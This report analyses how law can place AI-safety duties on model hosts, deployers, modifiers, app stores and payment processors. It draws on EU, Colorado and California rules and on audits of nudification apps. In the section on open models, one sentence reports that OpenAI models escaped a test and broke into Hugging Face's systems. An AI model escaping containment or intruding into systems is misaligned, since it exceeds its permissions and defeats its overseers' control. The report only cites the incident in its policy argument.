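Recognisable people appeared in only 3.6% of the requests. This matters for any law that relies on complaints, because celebrities have agents, lawyers and journalists looking out for them, while an ordinary woman may never learn that someone has made such an image.

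### Hugging Face's reply

The findings drew political attention in France and the United States. Loupia (2026), in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*, reported that France's High Commissioner for Children had referred them to the European Commission, a French police reporting service and the French media regulator. The Joint Economic Committee of the US Congress (2026) published a letter to Delangue from Senator Margaret Wood Hassan, the committee's most senior Democrat. She asked how many tools Hugging Face had removed and requested answers by 20 August.

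In a response that appeared in the magazine *WIRED* and is included in Hassan's letter, Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers of image-editing tools had adopted and said it was working on the problem. But it said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform would not be technically possible. Its policy already prohibits sexual content without explicit consent and any sexual content involving minors.

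The technical claim is plausible if it means a single filter for every Space. The author of each Space writes the program that receives requests, which might accept typed text, an uploaded sketch or a format the author invented. The program might also pass the request to another company's computers. Hugging Face supplies the machine but doesn't necessarily know which part of the incoming data is a prompt. In this respect it resembles a compute provider that can't inspect its customers' work.

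Even without a universal filter, Hugging Face could offer a standard image-editing component with built-in safeguards and require popular Spaces to use it. It could also test Spaces from the outside, as an ordinary visitor would. An August update to AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) describes a prototype that runs such tests automatically and found Spaces that could make non-consensual images. Hugging Face could run such a test before promoting a Space in search results and repeat it whenever the author changed the code.

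AI Forensics has not shown how accurate its prototype would be across 1.5 million Spaces. IBTimes UK's *Hugging Face Exposed as Hub for AI Deepfake Nudes* reports that AI Forensics also wants platform-level prompt filters and output screening, which would be harder to build. Still, Hugging Face can scan 3 million models for malware, so it probably has the resources to test its few thousand most popular image tools.

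### Why most flagged models could be harmless

Testing every model is more difficult because even an accurate test can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 0.5% of 2.9 million models break a rule, and that a test catches 95% of those models but also wrongly flags 2% of the others. These rates are invented. The results would be:

- 14,500 models break the rule, of which the test flags 13,775 and misses 725.
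- 2,885,500 models follow the rule, of which the test wrongly flags 57,710.

The test flags 71,485 models in total and is right about 13,775 of them, or 19%. About four out of five flagged models are harmless. In general,

share of flags that are correct = *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*),

where *p* is the share of models that break the rule, *c* is the share of those that the test catches, and *f* is the share of harmless models that it wrongly flags.

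Changing one number at a time shows what would help:

| Change | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|
| None | 19% |
| The test catches every model that breaks the rule | 20% |
| The test wrongly flags 0.2% of harmless models instead of 2% | 70% |
| The host tests only a group in which 10% of models break the rule | 84% |

Even a test that missed nothing would be wrong about most of the models it flagged. Reducing false alarms would be much more useful, as would concentrating on risky groups, such as image models whose descriptions name a real person. Reducing false alarms requires a better test, but a host could start concentrating on risky groups immediately, using the labels uploaders already provide.

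People could also review the flagged models. If each review took 20 minutes, 71,485 of them would take about 23,800 hours, or a year's work for around 14 people. Hugging Face could afford that, but a small rival perhaps could not. Some models would also need an expert reviewer, because dangerous knowledge of biology or hacking is harder to judge than a tool for making nude pictures.

A host liable for every model it misses may skip the reviews and delete everything the test flags, since most models are free and earn it little. A law could discourage this by accepting temporary measures during a review. The host might switch off the browser version, hide the model from search or require approval for downloads, much as Delangue first proposed for GPT-4chan. It would then delete the files only after someone had confirmed the problem.

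### What the law asks of hosts

The EU's Digital Services Act already applies to companies that store other people's content. A host is not liable for illegal content that it doesn't know about, but once it knows, it must act quickly to remove the content or block access. The Act sets out how this works in practice:

1. Anyone can send the host an electronic notice with the exact location of the content and an explanation of why it is illegal.
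2. The notice counts as knowledge if a careful host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination.
3. The host decides what to do and informs the person who sent the notice.
4. If it removes or restricts the content, it must give the uploader its reasons.

Governments can't use the Act to make hosts monitor everything they store. Hosts don't lose their protection just for voluntarily looking for illegal content. This avoids the problem in the early American cases, where moderation could increase a service's legal risk.

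The notice system works reasonably well for pictures that are obviously illegal. With a model file, the host may have to run the model to check whether a notice is correct, and the law may not say that the model itself is illegal. Gorwa and Veale concluded in 2024 that model-sharing sites fell between the rules for platforms and the rules for AI. That gap has since narrowed for one kind of AI system. From 2 December 2026, the EU bans AI systems designed to create intimate images without consent, and those that lack reasonable safeguards against creating them, so a person who reports such a system can cite a specific prohibition.

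The Act has stricter duties for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which must proactively assess and reduce the risks their services create for society. Hugging Face has 18 million users worldwide, so for now it seems too small for these duties to apply. This is uncertain because the Act also counts visitors without accounts.

California has a more specific rule for model hosts. State law requires developers of widely used generative AI systems to put hidden markers in images, video and audio so that others can tell where the material came from. From 1 January 2027, AB 853, enacted in 2025, prohibits sites that offer model weights or source code for download from knowingly making available a system that does not add these markers.

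Checking for a marker is easier than checking for a dangerous ability. A host can generate an image and see whether it has the marker, without guessing how people will use the model. However, separate code often adds the marker after the model has made the image, and anyone who downloads the system can delete that code. The marker requirement also applies only to developers whose systems have more than a million monthly users, which probably excludes nearly all models that individuals upload.

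The word "knowingly" weakens the rule further, because a host can avoid knowing about a missing marker by never testing for one. Under the European procedure, outsiders can inform a host by sending a notice. California could achieve something similar by requiring hosts to act on credible reports or to run a simple test on their most popular systems.

### Duties for the most capable open models

None of these rules deals with an open model that could help someone carry out a major cyberattack. The obligations that CEPS proposes for GitHub and Hugging Face could help if a public authority decided which models were too dangerous to distribute. The authority would publish those models' hashes, and each host would block exact copies and investigate close matches. There would be few enough models for people to check every match.

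Letting hosts make the decision themselves would be much riskier. They have little expertise in weapons or national security, and a private company would be deciding what researchers around the world could study. A host facing large penalties might also ban any capable model that lacked a famous developer to vouch for it.

An open letter in July 2026 argued against early restrictions on open-weight models, and an incident that month shows one possible drawback of such restrictions. According to Clubic, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems, and Hugging Face used an open model to defend itself. A ban on models with strong hacking skills would have denied defenders that option, while skilled attackers might have kept their copies.

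Removing a model also becomes less effective with time, because a few people may have copies on the day of its release, but thousands could a month later. Boudier told Clubic that the best open models now trail closed ones by only two and a half months, citing a report by Hugging Face itself. The company has an interest in making open models look good, and Epoch AI's scores suggested a longer lag in 2025. If the figure is right, though, an authority would have little time to act after a dangerous ability appears in a closed model and before it appears in an open one.

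A reasonable compromise would be to test the few most capable models before hosts distribute them widely and leave the rest alone unless someone reports a problem. The test would delay a release by days or weeks. It would cover DeepSeek's next large model, but not the thousands of small variants that people upload every day. It would also depend on developers choosing a regulated host, and they could publish the files on their own websites instead.

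### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Any duty on Hugging Face may soon fall on Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, which has very different interests. Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. The US Justice Department has asked whether the deal would let Nvidia capture a "fundamental distribution point for AI", according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*.

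Hugging Face earns little from most of the models it stores, but Nvidia, its new owner, makes money when people buy chips to run them, so it could be more reluctant to remove models. In the earlier example, a host liable for a model's full $10 of harm would remove it despite its $30 of benefit, because the host earned only $1 from it. If the model also led to $12 of profit on chips, Nvidia would keep it, which is better for society. But Nvidia would also keep it if the benefit to everyone were only $5, even though the model should then be removed because its harm would exceed its benefit.

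Nvidia can also afford much better testing and review than Hugging Face could on its own, and it has more to lose from a scandal or a large fine. It depends on the US government for licences to export its chips, so it would probably take an official request to remove a model seriously. This responsiveness might help in an emergency. It could also let the government influence which models people can download without passing a law or giving public reasons, and users outside the United States would have no say.

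Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face would give one company control over both chips and model hosting. Under the November export rule, Nvidia already has to find out whether foreign data centres are renting its chips to restricted companies. It would then also decide what to do about models from some of those companies. A regulator would have fewer firms to supervise but fewer independent sources of information. If Nvidia ignored a problem that helped chip sales, there might be no other company of similar size able to report it.

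Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has promised that Hugging Face will stay open to models and chips from across the industry, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest*. Boudier also says the sale changes nothing for users. If developers stopped believing these promises, they might move their models to other sites. The added competition would reduce Nvidia's power over open AI, but it would also spread the files among more hosts and make any duty to remove them harder to enforce.

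## Companies that deploy or modify models

A company that uses a model to rank job applicants knows what the model is used for and whom a mistake would hurt, while a model host rarely learns what people do with the files they download. Legislators can therefore attach duties to the use of a model instead of its training. An employer then has the same duties whether its model came from Google or an anonymous account, and whether training took 10^22 or 10^26 FLOP.

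Modifiers are harder to place than deployers, because they use one model and produce another. European law has separate rules for them.

### What European deployers must do

The EU's AI Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which is a finished product that contains a model. It classes some systems as high-risk. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit decisions, while Annex I covers products already subject to safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices. Most duties fall on the provider, the Act's term for whoever develops a system or model, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name.

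Deployers of high-risk systems have duties too. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, a bank that uses such a system to assess loan applications must:

- follow the provider's instructions and have trained staff with real authority oversee the system;
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative;
- monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months;
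- tell applicants that it is using the system;
- suspend the system and alert the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think that the system puts people's health, safety or rights at risk;
- report serious incidents immediately.

Employers must inform workers before using a high-risk system on them, and public bodies may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU's register. If a deployer, such as a bank, can't reach the system's provider about an incident, the provider's reporting rules apply to the deployer.

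None of these duties is binding yet. The 2026 amendments to the Act, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains that the Commission had wanted to wait until technical standards and guidance were ready, but legislators preferred fixed dates.

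### When someone else becomes the provider

A company can acquire a provider's duties without having built the original system or model. The table lists the main ways this can happen.

| What the company does | What it becomes the provider of |
|---|---|
| Puts its own name on a high-risk system | The system |
| Substantially modifies a high-risk system | The system |
| Gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose | The system |
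| Modifies a general-purpose model using more than a third of the original compute | The modified model |
| Sells a product in the EU containing a model whose developer has excluded the EU | The original model |

The European Commission's *Article 25* sets out the three rules about systems, which apply to deployers, distributors, importers and other third parties. Suppose a recruitment agency subscribes to a general-purpose assistant for writing emails, then starts using it to rank applicants. Hiring is a high-risk use, so the agency becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The agency must show that the system meets the AI Act's requirements, and the assistant's developer is no longer the provider of that system.

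Under the 2026 amendments, the original provider must help its replacement by supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and ways the system fails, and giving targeted access for testing. This duty doesn't apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A developer can therefore avoid the duty with a sentence in its terms of service, and most developers of general assistants have an obvious reason to write one. The agency would then have to meet a provider's obligations without knowing the system as well as the original provider does.

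It is also unclear how much change counts as a substantial modification. In June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on this question and on how companies along the supply chain should divide their responsibilities, according to CERRE.

### A third of the original compute

The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the result. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) propose a test. A modifier becomes the provider if

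compute used for the modification > 1/3 × compute used to train the original model.

Suppose a French company retrains an open model that took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The company becomes a provider if the retraining uses more than 10^25 FLOP, which would cost about $14 million at the chip speed and price assumed earlier for compute providers. A $1,400 fine-tune to remove the model's safeguards would use far less compute than that threshold.

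Companies that modify a model often don't know how much compute the original developer used. If they can't estimate it, the guidelines substitute a standard figure.

| Original model | Modifier becomes a provider above | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Known to have used 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | $14 million |
| Systemic-risk model, compute unknown | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | $4.6 million |
| Other general-purpose model, compute unknown | 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP | $46,000 |

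Systemic-risk models have usually used more than 10^25 FLOP in training, so a modifier that doesn't know the original model's training compute faces a lower threshold than one that does, and therefore has a reason to ask for the figure.

The Commission chose a relative threshold because the same modification needs more compute on a larger model. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, *N*, multiplied by the number of training examples, *D*. If the modifier retrains the whole model, *N* doesn't change, and

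modification compute / original compute ≈ (*N* × *D*_new) / (*N* × *D*_old) = *D*_new / *D*_old.

A company that modifies a model therefore becomes a provider when it trains it on about a third as much data as the original developer used. For a model trained on 15 trillion words, that would be another 5 trillion words.

A company that modifies an ordinary general-purpose model beyond the threshold only has to document its own changes and the data it used for them. If the original model posed a systemic risk, however, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The company must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

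The guidelines acknowledge that few companies will meet this test and describe it as mainly forward-looking. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that those who modify a model become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

Compute is also a poor measure of how much a modification matters. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites research on ways to improve a model after its original training. Most of the methods improved benchmark results more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. On those figures, someone could spend $35,000 modifying a model trained with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP and get the benchmark results of one trained with 1.25 × 10^25, which is above the EU's systemic-risk threshold. They would have used only 1% of the original compute,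 far below the one-third needed to become a provider. The gains vary by task, so the modified model wouldn't match the one trained with more compute on every ability.

The Commission could look beyond compute, because its underlying standard is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The one-third compute figure is only an indication of such a change. Removing a powerful model's safeguards could plausibly meet the standard, but the FAQ's narrower wording suggests that the Commission doesn't plan to apply it this way, at least for now.

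### Models whose developers have excluded the EU

The other rule for general-purpose models can apply to a company that has done no training. Suppose a developer in Singapore trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and supplies it to a Swiss software company under a licence that clearly forbids any use in the EU. The Swiss company puts the model in a legal research tool and sells the tool to German law firms anyway.

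If a Swiss company builds a tool on a Singaporean developer's model and sells it in the EU, the European Commission's guidelines treat the model as being on the EU market. The developer would normally be the provider, but if its licence excludes the EU, the Swiss company becomes the provider instead. If training the model took more than 10^25 FLOP, the company must meet all the obligations for models with systemic risk. It must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU.

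EU practice already includes the kind of fallback governments may need when they can't rely on a list of developers. When a developer withdraws from the market, its duties pass to the next company that brings the model to users. The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act, but the Commission says it will enforce the Act on this basis.

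The Swiss company would struggle to comply because it would have to document the training and publish a summary of the training data, and only the developer has that information. The developer has little reason to help a customer that has broken its licence. The company's realistic options are to replace the model or leave the EU market, so the rule is more likely to keep such models out of European products than to make them safer.

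The rule also applies only if the developer has excluded the EU. If an anonymous group publishes a model without that exclusion, the group is still legally the provider, and the Commission has nobody to contact. A broader fallback could pass the duties to companies using the model whenever its developer fails to appoint a representative or answer the Commission's letters. That would cover many more companies, including some that don't know who trained the model they use.

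### Options for regulating modifiers

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, studied whether governments should regulate modifiers directly. They use a broad definition that includes people who leave the weights alone but add software that lets a model use tools or work through long tasks. They compare three approaches:

- **Regulate modifiers.** Governments could require them to register, document their changes, test the modified model or add safeguards.
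- **Regulate the original developers.** Developers could have to test how easily others can make their models more dangerous, check who wants to fine-tune them, and limit what those customers can do.
- **Avoid new regulation.** Governments could issue voluntary guidance or clarify when courts should hold modifiers liable for harm.

Regulating modifiers lets an authority intervene against the person who created the danger, but modifiers are numerous and varied. About 1,000 organisations used Microsoft's service for using and adapting OpenAI models in early 2023, and more than 18,000 did by the end of that year. Supervising so many would be expensive, and the cost of compliance could drive out small companies. Modifiers may also be unable to find or fix the risks they create, because they know little about the original model. Williams and colleagues cite a study in which fine-tuning on ordinary,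 harmless data accidentally weakened models' safeguards.

Placing duties on the original developers would keep the number of regulated companies small, but many of those duties would be impractical for open models. DeepSeek can't check who is fine-tuning a copy of its weights on someone else's computer. The developer of a closed model can't predict every modification either, and might respond to strict liability by banning useful ones.

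Williams and colleagues recommend starting with voluntary guidance, making the original developers account for likely modifications, and monitoring whether modified models cause harm. If these steps are not enough, governments could add duties for a small group of modifiers. A modifier would belong to this group if the original model was already regulated and either of these was true:

- It knowingly or deliberately made a significant change to the model's safeguards.
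- It had other reasons to think that the modified model could pose an unacceptable risk, such as a warning from the original developer.

The company would then have to register and show that it either had not raised the risk to an unacceptable level or had taken effective measures against it.

This legal test is better than the one-third rule at identifying dangerous modifications, because it would cover someone who deliberately removed a powerful model's safeguards for $1,400. Its weakness is the word "knowingly", because a company that never tests its modified model may not find out that the safeguards have stopped working. A legislature could require a basic safety test after any fine-tuning of a regulated model, which would be inexpensive if the original developer published the test.

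The recommendation to wait for evidence was reasonable when Williams and colleagues found few verified cases of harm from modified models. It is less convincing for sexual images, since the Oxford Internet Institute counted almost 35,000 deepfake models. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, waiting for enough harm could mean waiting for a disaster, so governments would need to watch for changes in what modified models can do as well as for harm.

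### Colorado's narrower law

American states have mostly regulated either the developers of the most advanced models or specific products such as companion chatbots. National Law Review's *Colorado’s Revamped AI Law Charts a New Course* (2026) points out that Colorado's law fits neither approach, because it covers important decisions in many industries and divides duties between developers and deployers.

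Colorado passed the first version of its AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026), a guide by the law firm Jones Walker, lists what the legislature dropped. Deployers no longer need to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by algorithms, run a risk management programme or assess the system's impact every year.

Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 14 May 2026. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. A system comes under the law if it materially influences such a decision. Suppose a landlord uses software to score prospective tenants. The landlord must:

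1. give clear notice that it uses an automated system;
2. explain a rejection in plain language within 30 days, including the software's role;
3. on request, let the applicant correct inaccurate personal data;
4. offer a review, where commercially reasonable, by a trained person who can overrule the software.

The software's developer must tell the landlord what the system is for, what kinds of data it was trained on, where it performs badly and how to monitor it. The attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation, and small businesses are not exempt, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026). Until 2030, the attorney general must first give a company 60 days to fix any fixable problem.

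Colorado published draft rules for the law in August 2026, revised them on 6 October and scheduled a hearing for 26 October. Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) notes that enforcement also depends on litigation involving the developer xAI. By late October, a federal court had temporarily barred the attorney general from enforcing the law, at the parties' joint request. Companies must still comply from 1 January, though it may not be possible to penalise them at first.

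The new law helps people challenge a decision after it has gone against them, but it doesn't make deployers look for problems beforehand, as the old one would have. That is a big loss for anyone who wants deployers to replace developers as the main safeguard, because a rejected tenant can contest a score but is unlikely to discover that the software treats a whole group unfairly.

### A federal bill that would leave use to the states

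States may soon have more reason to regulate deployers. On 4 June 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models but let them regulate how people use AI. According to CNA's *US House lawmakers release draft bill to prohibit state AI rules*, states could no longer require developers to test models before releasing them.

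Under a discussion draft in Congress, the federal government would take over some of this work. Developers that make the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish safety plans and hire independent auditors every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). These duties would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

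A developer below the bill's revenue threshold would escape the main federal duties, and states couldn't impose their own rules on how it trained its models. Companies that used those models would become the states' most obvious target, so the bill would push states towards regulating intermediaries even if the list of developers stayed short.

A proposed federal AI bill might make it harder for deployers to comply with state law. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the bill would displace a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. Developers could argue that Colorado's requirement to tell deployers about training data also regulates development, so the bill would displace it too. Colorado could reasonably reply that its rule covers only products that influence particular decisions.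 If the developers won, deployers would keep their duties but lose information they need to carry them out.

The sponsors released the draft for comment before introducing it, and trade unions and consumer groups objected. Congress has rejected broader limits on state AI laws before. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a larger bill.

### How well deployers can do the job

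The case for placing duties on deployers assumes that they know how a model will affect people, can be found by authorities, and can change the product when something goes wrong.

Deployers usually know the context in which a model is used. A hospital knows which patients a system will assess and what happens if it misses an illness, while the model's developer may not know that the hospital uses it. But deployers can't find faults in a model from the context alone. A deployer that can't inspect the model has to judge it by its results, and a small organisation has too few results to do this reliably.

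Suppose a hiring tool recommends 20% of men and 15% of equally qualified women. An employer with 100 applicants of each sex would see a gap of about five percentage points on average, but chance alone would typically move the gap by

√(0.20 × 0.80 / 100 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 100) ≈ 0.054,

or 5.4 points. The employer couldn't tell whether the tool was biased. With 10,000 applicants of each sex, the typical chance variation falls to about half a point, so the bias would be obvious. A duty to monitor therefore works much better for a large employer, or for a developer that can combine results from all its customers.

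Authorities can easily find a bank, hospital or employer that uses a model, even when the model's developer is anonymous or abroad. There are far too many deployers for one AI office to supervise, but many already have a regulator with inspectors who know the industry. A health regulator, for example, only needs to deal with hospitals. The AI Act uses this existing oversight by letting banks meet their monitoring duty through the internal controls that financial law already requires.

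Duties on deployers do almost nothing to stop criminals who run their own models. Someone who downloads a model, removes its safeguards and uses it to write malware is that model's deployer, but won't keep logs for the police or suspend the system after a serious incident. The police may never identify them. If the same person uses a company's chatbot instead, the company can notice and close the account, much as an inference service can. The duties are therefore useful against carelessness by legitimate organisations and against criminals who depend on those organisations.

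Deployers can also change how they use a product. A hospital can stop using a system, restrict it to simple cases, have a doctor check each result or buy a different system, but it usually can't correct the model itself. The European duty to suspend a risky system suits hospitals well because they can act without knowing what caused the problem. Human review is less dependable. A doctor who sees only a risk score has little basis for overruling it, and checking every case properly may take as long as working without the system.

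Small firms would bear a disproportionate share of the cost. If keeping the required records costs $20,000 a year, an employer with 200 applicants pays $100 per applicant, while one with 200,000 pays 10 cents. A small firm might stop using AI or buy from a large vendor that handles the paperwork. A legislature could reduce the burden on small firms by scaling the duties to the number of people affected. It could also let small deployers rely on the developer's tests, provided they followed the developer's instructions and reported problems.

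### Contracts, documents and insurance

Deployers can ask for the missing information in a contract. Under Article 25, the provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with its suppliers covering the information, technical access and other help it needs to comply. The AI Office may publish voluntary template contract terms, which would help companies that can't afford to negotiate their own. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a guide by the law firm Orrick, also suggests contract terms for companies that license and modify general-purpose models.

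Article 25 exempts free and open-source components from the written agreement, but not general-purpose models. A company that builds a hiring tool on a downloaded model therefore seems to need an agreement with the model's developer, who may not be willing to sign one. In practice the company gets a standard licence that anyone can accept, which includes no promise of help and may not give the developer's real name.

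Powerful suppliers can also use contracts to shift the risk to their customers. Colorado's law restricts this. According to Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*, the bill prevents developers and deployers from contracting out of liability for discrimination that results solely from their own actions. If both contributed, courts divide responsibility by fault. For example, if a landlord uses tenant-scoring software as instructed and the software discriminates, the developer can't use their contract to make the landlord pay for the developer's mistake.

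Documentation duties help companies that lack the bargaining power to negotiate good terms. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build on them, but it exempts most open-source models below the systemic-risk level. Companies that can't get a useful contract may therefore not get documentation either. Colorado's August draft would require companies in the middle of the supply chain to collect information from the original developer and pass it on. It would also let developers withhold trade secrets if they followed a set procedure, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Proposes Detailed Rules Implementing New ADMT And Chatbot Laws* (2026).

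The same draft puts pressure on buyers. A deployer would break the rules if it couldn't explain how a system influenced a decision, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Unveils New Proposed Rules Implementing Revamped AI Act* (2026). Employers would then have a strong reason to avoid tools from vendors that won't explain them. This seems the most promising answer to the information gap, because it can deter employers from using a model that nobody can explain, even when the state can't identify or reach the developer.

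Insurance could help detect bias when each deployer has too few results to find it alone. An insurer with 1,000 clients that each used the same hiring tool on 200 applicants could study all 200,000 results. It could also charge less for well-documented systems and refuse to cover the rest. But an insurer might exclude AI from its policies, especially while it has few past claims on which to base a price. A legislature could make insurance compulsory for high-risk uses, as many countries do for driving, but insurers would first have to be willing to sell it.

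## App stores, payment processors and search engines

Some companies that build products on AI models are as hard to reach as anonymous developers. They may give a false address or have no office in the countries where they do business. But if they sell to the public, customers have to find the product, install it and pay for it. To do so, they usually use a search engine or advertising network, an app store and a payment processor, all of which governments can find.

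The best evidence of what these distribution channels can achieve comes from nudification apps, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a realistic nude image. Watchdogs and journalists have repeatedly tested the apps, and app stores, payment companies and governments have acted against them.

### What each channel controls and knows

| Channel | Controls | Can observe | How a seller can avoid it |
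|---|---|---|---|
| App store | Installation on phones | The app, its description, and how it behaves in a test | Offer the service on a website |
| Payment processor | Income from card payments | The business, its website and its sales | Take cryptocurrency or bank transfers, or charge nothing |
| Search engine | Discovery | Public web pages and what people search for | Share links on social media or in chat groups |
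| Advertising network | Discovery | The advert, the advertiser's account and the linked page | Open new accounts or advertise elsewhere |

None of these companies normally sees the model behind a product. A phone app often sends the user's photograph to a server, where a model edits it. The app's developer can switch models without submitting a new version to the app store.

The app's developer may not know much about the model either. *Dangerous by Design*, an April 2026 investigation by the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, describes a test of Uncensored AI, an app in Apple's store. The app sent a photograph of a clothed woman to xAI's model Grok and returned a topless picture. The app's developer, in Tokyo, claimed to have had "no idea" that Grok could do this, tightened the moderation settings and kept using Grok. In the same investigation, Grok's own app refused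 to undress women.

A store that judged these two apps by their model would have been wrong about one of them. Stores can avoid this mistake by testing what each app does, which requires no knowledge of the model. But xAI was better placed than any store to fix the problem in every app that used Grok.

### Two audits of Apple's and Google's stores

The April investigation followed the Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises*, published in January 2026. In both, researchers uploaded AI-generated pictures of clothed women and tried to undress the women using only free features.

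| | January 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How researchers chose apps | Searches such as "nudify", plus a list from the broadcaster CNBC | Top ten results for seven search terms |
| Apple apps that could undress women | 47 | 18 of 46 tested |
| Google apps that could undress women | 55 | 20 of 49 tested |
| Total downloads | 705 million | 483 million |
| Total revenue | $117 million | $122 million |
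| Apple's removals | 27 or 28 | 15 |
| Google's removals | 31 | 7 |

The audit found 64 different apps, 38 of which were in both stores in January. Many were general tools for making videos or swapping faces, and most of their downloads may have been unrelated to undressing anyone. The researchers also counted apps that put women in bikinis, and some that they couldn't test for free but that advertised such images on their home screens, so probably fewer than 64 could produce full nudity.

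Both companies already had rules against these apps, and Google's policy specifically mentions apps that "claim to undress people". Yet they removed more than half of the apps on the January list only after the watchdog and CNBC contacted them. Google removed its 31 apps within hours of telling CNBC that a review was under way. The stores could act fast but, like firms under a notice rule, they left much of the searching to others.

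Apple and Google were also more cautious about removing a famous app. In January, users of X were getting its built-in Grok chatbot to undress women and children in images. Three US senators called on the companies to remove the X and Grok apps, but both apps stayed in both stores.

The second audit found that about 40% of the leading search results could undress women, so the January removals had not removed all such apps from the stores. It did not track whether the removed apps came back. When the researchers retested three of the original apps, DreamFace, RemakeFace and Collart, they no longer produced nudes but still put women in bikinis.

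Apple's and Google's own systems helped people find such apps. In three of the seven Apple searches, the first result was an advert for an app that could undress women. Apple's autocomplete suggestions led to nine such apps, and Google's led to two.

The stores take up to 30% of what users spend inside an app, which would be at most $35 million of the $117 million. The Tech Transparency Project suggests this income may explain the weak enforcement. But the sum is tiny for Apple and Google, and the cost of testing every app seems at least as likely a reason.

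Reading an app's description takes less work than testing the app, but is less effective. Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in Apple and Google stores* reports that many developers of face-swapping apps advertise on porn sites while giving the stores a harmless description. The unsafe apps in Indicator's audit had almost 60 million downloads from Google Play alone.

### Adverts and websites outside the stores

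A developer may hide an app's purpose from the app store but reveal it in adverts, where the advertising network can see it. Bellingcat's *Meta’s Suit Against Hong Kong Firm Was Just the Beginning* (2025) describes a group of apps called CrushAI, whose social media adverts offered to make nude images of real women, while the apps' official descriptions gave a different purpose. CrushAI had bought thousands of adverts on Facebook and Instagram through fake profiles. In June 2025 Meta, which owns both platforms, sued a Hong Kong company that it held responsible. Bellingcat then found two more companies with apparent links to the apps.

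Indicator's *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year* found that at least 5,909 of the ads, about half, promoted websites or publishers that Indicator had already reported to Meta. Meta could have blocked these ads by checking them against a list of earlier offenders, without any new detection technology.

Without apps or adverts, users could still go to a website. 444's *Mától tilos a meztelenítő AI-appok használata* (2026), a Hungarian news report, cites research by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue on 181 nudification sites. Together the sites averaged more than 40 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026, though this may count someone who used several sites more than once. App stores cannot remove these sites, but many of the sites need a way to take payments.

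### How payment companies changed Civitai's rules

In 2025 payment processors forced major changes at Civitai, the site that hosted most of the deepfake models in the Oxford Internet Institute's study. Civitai sold memberships and a currency called Buzz, which users spent on generating images. The site first banned several kinds of extreme sexual content. According to 404 Media's *Civitai Is Banning AI-Generated Incest and Diapers*, it also stopped creators from earning money from images of real people and made those images harder to find.

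These changes didn't satisfy Civitai's card processor. *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (Civitai, 2025) told users that the processor would stop handling the site's payments that Friday. It stopped a day early, without warning. Civitai planned to accept cryptocurrency and bank transfers while it looked for another processor, and said it had enough money to continue for months.

On 22 May, the day it lost card payments, Civitai banned all models and images of real people. Civitai explained in its *Policy Update* (2025) that specialist payment companies required this before they would continue talks, and that the site had to finish the removals within a week. The ban also covered harmless pictures, including fan art of Harrison Ford as Indiana Jones. Civitai also mentioned the EU's AI Act and the new US Take It Down Act, but neither law required it to delete such fan art.

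404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reported that Tensor.Art, another image-model site, then temporarily restricted pornographic models and models of celebrities under similar pressure. Within weeks, payment companies had changed the rules at two of the main sites for these models. The EU's ban on nudification systems took effect more than 18 months after Civitai's ban.

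Civitai's users had started saving the models before the site deleted them. Hundreds of people joined a channel on the chat service Discord to find copies and upload them to Hugging Face, some using software that transferred files in batches. They gave the files names such as "Test model", so nobody could find them by searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name. A separate website let users look up a deleted model and follow a link to its new copy.

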